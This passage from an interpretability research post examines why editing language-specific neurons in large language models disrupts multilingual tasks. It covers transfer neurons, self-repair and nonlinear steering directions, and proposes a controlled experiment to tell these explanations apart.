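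What counts as one function of a neuron also depends on the researcher. Cammarata notes that the percentages change with choices such as whether to treat closely related idioms in two languages as the same thing. Such choices hardly matter for most purposes, but they are central for a neuron that LAPE labels as Hindi, where the question is whether the neuron responds to a meaning or to its expression in Hindi.

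Each pole is counted separately, so a neuron with one function when its output is positive and another when it is negative counts as two clean poles. The neuron's output can still switch sign when the gate value is fixed, so the edit can affect both functions.

Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's output vector with the J-lens, a tool that estimates which words a change at one layer will promote. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens averages the effects of small changes over many token positions. This average could miss a neuron that pushes XNLI answers towards "contradiction" for some sentence pairs and towards "entailment" for others.

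A neuron with a single function can carry information about both the language and the task. Suppose a neuron helps choose Hindi verb endings. It fires mainly in Hindi, and its activation differs between the past and future tenses. Fixing its value could remove the difference between "she left" and "she will leave", which might determine whether one sentence entails another.

### What a constant does to a neuron with one job

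The companion post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", because the amount it writes depends on the context. Overwriting the gate with a constant removes much of this dependence. If the "John" neuron's gate were open on every token, the neuron would affect the probability of "John" even in sentences about cooking or tax law.

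An edit might even reverse this neuron's effect. Without the edit, the gate is almost always closed unless the up-projection is negative, and the negative output promotes "John". If an edit holds the gate open on a token where the up-projection is positive, the neuron pushes the model away from "John" instead.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons exert most of their influence through extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks raised the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, by only 2.9%.

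This may explain why high constants often fail to strengthen a language. Suppose an edit sets a neuron's activation to its 90th percentile. The edit raises the activation on nine tokens out of ten, often ones where the neuron is normally barely active. It lowers the activation on the rest, including all those above the 97th percentile, and so weakens the neuron where it probably matters most.

Tigges and colleagues also had another model estimate a neuron's activation on each token from a short description of the neuron. Using these estimates reversed 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron. This suggests that much of a neuron's contribution depends on context in ways a description can capture. But they didn't compare the estimates with replacing the activation with its mean, so some of the recovery may come from restoring the neuron's average output.

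These results may not carry over fully to Llama 3.1 or Mistral Nemo, which are dense models that use all their neurons on every token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the dense Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, compared with 7.8% in the experiment by Tigges and colleagues. The number of neurons needed per token still rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has far more neurons. If Llama 3.1 8B needed 25% of its neurons, it would need about 115,000 on each token.

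LAPE's neurons also fire often, so their ordinary activations may matter more than those of a neuron that is nearly always quiet.

### Transfer neurons

These edits may disrupt the task because the model can't handle a language without certain neurons. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) tested the idea that a few neurons (Type-1 transfer neurons) move text from a language's own representation into one that all languages share, and others (Type-2) move it back.

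They looked for entry neurons in layers 1 to 20 of three models with 32 layers each. For Japanese, they averaged the model's states at a layer over Japanese sentences and their English translations, and treated this average, C, as the centre of the shared representation. If h is the state just before the feed-forward block, p is a neuron's activation (the gate times the up-projection) and d is the vector it writes, the neuron's score is the average over sentences of

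cos(h + pd, C) − cos(h, C)

A positive score means the neuron's output moves the state closer to the centre. For exit neurons, in layers 21 to 32, C is the average of the Japanese states alone. Tezuka and Inoue took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons of each type, about 0.2% of the model's neurons.

#### Zeroing the entry neurons

They then set the entry neurons to zero and asked the models factual questions from MKQA, a multilingual test. As a control, they zeroed 1,000 random neurons from the same layers. The table shows the change in F1, in points, for the entry neurons and then for the random ones. It covers only questions on which the unedited model scored above 50. Average F1 on those questions was between 64 and 73 before editing.

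| Model | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −15, −1 | −6, −1 | −41, −3 | −49, −4 |
| Mistral 7B | −6, −1 | −5, 0 | −13, −1 | −21, −2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | −5, 0 | −11, 0 | −16, −2 | −28, −1 |

The questions were chosen because the unedited model did well on them, so almost any edit would lower the scores. The random control accounts for this, and editing the entry neurons lowered scores far more than the control did in most cases.

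They found the same contrast on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual exam test. These are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Language | No edit | Random neurons zeroed | Entry neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Japanese | 20.3 | 20.0 | 0 |
| | Korean | 21.2 | 21.0 | 0 |
| | French | 27.1 | 27.3 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | Japanese | 17.5 | 17.1 | 7.2 |
| | Korean | 15.9 | 16.1 | 4.5 |
| | French | 24.6 | 24.6 | 14.8 |
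| Aya Expanse 8B | Japanese | 26.5 | 26.4 | 16.9 |
| | Korean | 27.0 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| | French | 32.1 | 31.9 | 23.7 |

The models do seem to need entry neurons, but Llama's result is weak evidence for Tezuka and Inoue's conclusion that these neurons are critical for reasoning. The questions have up to ten options, so a model that reasoned badly but still picked an option would score about 10%. Llama scored zero in every subject, which means it gave no usable answers. In a separate writing test, it produced gibberish when these neurons were zeroed. Aya's results are better evidence, because that model still wrote mostly coherent text.

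The damage also may not come from blocking the move into a shared representation. Tezuka and Inoue's measurements show that Dutch and Italian start out close to English, while Japanese and Korean have further to move. Blocking the move should hurt Japanese and Korean more, but on MKQA, Dutch and Italian lost the most in all three models.

The scoring rule could explain this. The centre C includes whatever all sentences have in common, so a neuron that writes the same large amount on every input can score highly without moving anything between languages. Removing such a neuron could harm the model in any language.

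#### Are these the neurons that LAPE selects?

The neurons these edits change are mostly not specific to one language. Tezuka and Inoue measured how much of the variation in each neuron's activation could be explained by whether a sentence was in the target language. In Llama 3, the average share was 3% to 5% for the Dutch, Korean and Italian entry neurons, 16% for the Japanese entry neurons, and 16% to 25% for exit neurons. Zeroing another language's entry neurons also changed the model's states about as much as zeroing the language's own.

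The neurons in Mondal and colleagues' experiments are probably more like exit neurons. When Tezuka and Inoue zeroed exit neurons, the models sometimes answered sensibly in the wrong language. Asked in Japanese for an email apologising for a missed deadline, Llama wrote one in English, but many of its other outputs were gibberish.

If the neurons found with LAPE mainly help the model write in a language, zeroing them should hurt written answers more than classification. This fits Mondal and colleagues' results, where zeroing these neurons hurt written answers on XQuAD far more than label predictions on XNLI. But losing the neurons' contribution can't easily explain why setting their activations to high constants, which should keep them active, sometimes did just as much harm.

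### Are the edited states off-distribution?

Setting several neurons to a percentile of their own activations can create a very unusual combination, even if each value is common for its neuron. A neuron is at or below its 5th percentile on 5% of tokens. If ten neurons varied independently, all ten would be that low together on about one token in ten trillion. Real neurons are correlated, so the true rate would be higher, but an edit that sets hundreds of neurons to their 5th percentiles almost certainly creates a state the model has never produced.

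In the transfer-neuron experiments, Tezuka and Inoue compared each language's average state at layer 20 before and after they zeroed its entry neurons. The cosine between the two states, which would be 1 if the direction hadn't changed, was 0.89 to 0.95 in Aya and 0.83 to 0.88 in Mistral. In Llama it was only −0.15 to 0.06, so the edited state pointed in an essentially unrelated direction. The models whose states moved furthest also lost the largest share of their MMLU-ProX scores.

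We'd expect this if unfamiliar states cause the damage, but also if the task depends on the neurons' output, since removing that output changes later states too. The random control doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because random neurons probably write much less to the residual stream than neurons chosen for how much they move it. A fairer control would use random neurons that write just as much.

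Random shifts in the distribution-aware experiments showed that the size of an edit isn't enough to predict its effect. Setting LAPE's Hindi neurons to very different percentiles also made little difference on XQuAD. The off-distribution explanation is incomplete without an account of which unusual states do harm, and no one has yet shown how to predict this for language neurons.

### Self-repair can hide a neuron's role

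When a researcher removes part of a model, later layers sometimes make up for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed this with a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used factual prompts that the model completed correctly, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured each layer's contribution to the score of the word the model had originally preferred.

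In the examples studied, a later attention layer contributed more after an earlier one was removed. The late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred word's score, lowered it less.

Suppose the attention layer normally adds 3 to the right word's score. When the edit removes that layer, a later attention layer adds 1 more than usual and the feed-forward layers subtract 0.5 less. The score falls by only 1.5, so the removed layer looks half as important as it was. For most prompts and layers, the measured fall was smaller than the layer's direct contribution.

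So Hindi neurons may do something useful on Hindi text even if zeroing them hardly changes accuracy. Self-repair may partly explain why zeroing LAPE's neurons barely affected XNLI. It's harder to argue that self-repair makes zeroing neurons less disruptive than setting them to other constants, because McGrath and colleagues saw repair after inserting values from other prompts, not zeros.

They also studied whole attention layers, and zeroing a few hundred feed-forward neurons may not trigger the same response. Comparing the outputs of later layers before and after zeroing Hindi neurons could test this. If the later layers contribute more to the right answer after the edit, the drop in accuracy understates the neurons' role.

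### Does a direction have one meaning?

Strengthening a language by raising its neurons' activations relies on the assumptions that a larger change in one direction produces more of the same effect and that adding two directions combines their effects. Hewitt argues that neither assumption is reliable, because one vector steered a model towards four different tasks at four strengths, and the sum of two vectors triggered an unrelated task.

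A network needs very little machinery to respond to one strength and ignore others. Let z be the position of the residual stream along some direction, and let ReLU be the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Three neurons can together compute

ReLU(z − 1) − 2ReLU(z − 2) + ReLU(z − 3)

The result is 0 when z is 1 or less, rises to 1 when z is 2, and returns to 0 when z is 3 or more. A later layer that reads this sum would respond to a moderate push but not a strong one, and other neurons could respond to the strong one.

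One objection is that vectors trained to behave like this may be unnatural. Hewitt replies that average activations, which researchers often use for steering, are unnatural too, and that trained vectors steer better with fewer side effects. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear. The note proves that a direction can have several meanings, but not that language directions usually do.

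Neurons' own directions appear to be useful at suitable strengths. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. But Hewitt's result rules out extrapolating to stronger or combined edits. If setting Hindi neurons to their mean helps, setting them to their 95th percentile may not help more. If editing Hindi neurons and editing Urdu neurons each help, editing both together may not. Adding to a neuron's activation can fail for the same reason, even though it preserves the neuron's variation.

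### An experiment to separate the explanations

The existing comparisons change several things at once. A cleaner test would edit the same neurons by the same amount and vary only whether the new activation still depends on the input.

Suppose a neuron's activation a has mean μ and standard deviation σ on Hindi text. Three edits then produce exactly the same average squared change, 2σ²:

| Edit | New activation | Still follows the input? |
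|---|---|---|
| Add | a + 1.41σ | Yes |
| Replace | μ + σ | No |
| Swap | The activation from another Hindi token | No |

If a neuron's activation has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4, adding 0.57 to it, replacing it with 1.0, or swapping in its value from another token would each produce an average squared change of 0.32. The swap should take every neuron's value from the same token, so that the combination is one the model has actually produced.

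The edits should act on the product of the gate and the up-projection, because this is what reaches the residual stream. Equal changes to individual neurons may not add up to equal changes in the stream, so the experimenter should measure the total change in the stream and adjust the added amount and the constant until both change it as much as the swap does. Running the first two edits with the sign reversed (a − 1.41σ and μ − σ) would show whether weakening the neurons does more harm than strengthening them.

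The same edits should also be applied to random neurons that write as much to the stream, and to language neurons that appear to have only one job. The explanations then predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Shared neurons | Replacing and swapping hurt more than adding, but not for neurons with one job |
| Lost variation | Replacing and swapping hurt more than adding, even for neurons with one job |
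| Necessary work | Reversed edits hurt most, mainly in Hindi, and swapping does little harm |
| Off-distribution states | Adding and replacing hurt more than swapping, and matched random neurons do similar harm |

The best place to start testing these explanations would be LAPE's Chinese neurons on XQuAD, because even the best constant seriously hurt performance there. With most of the other sets, the best constant lowered the score by a point or less, so the explanations would be hard to tell apart with 1,190 test questions.
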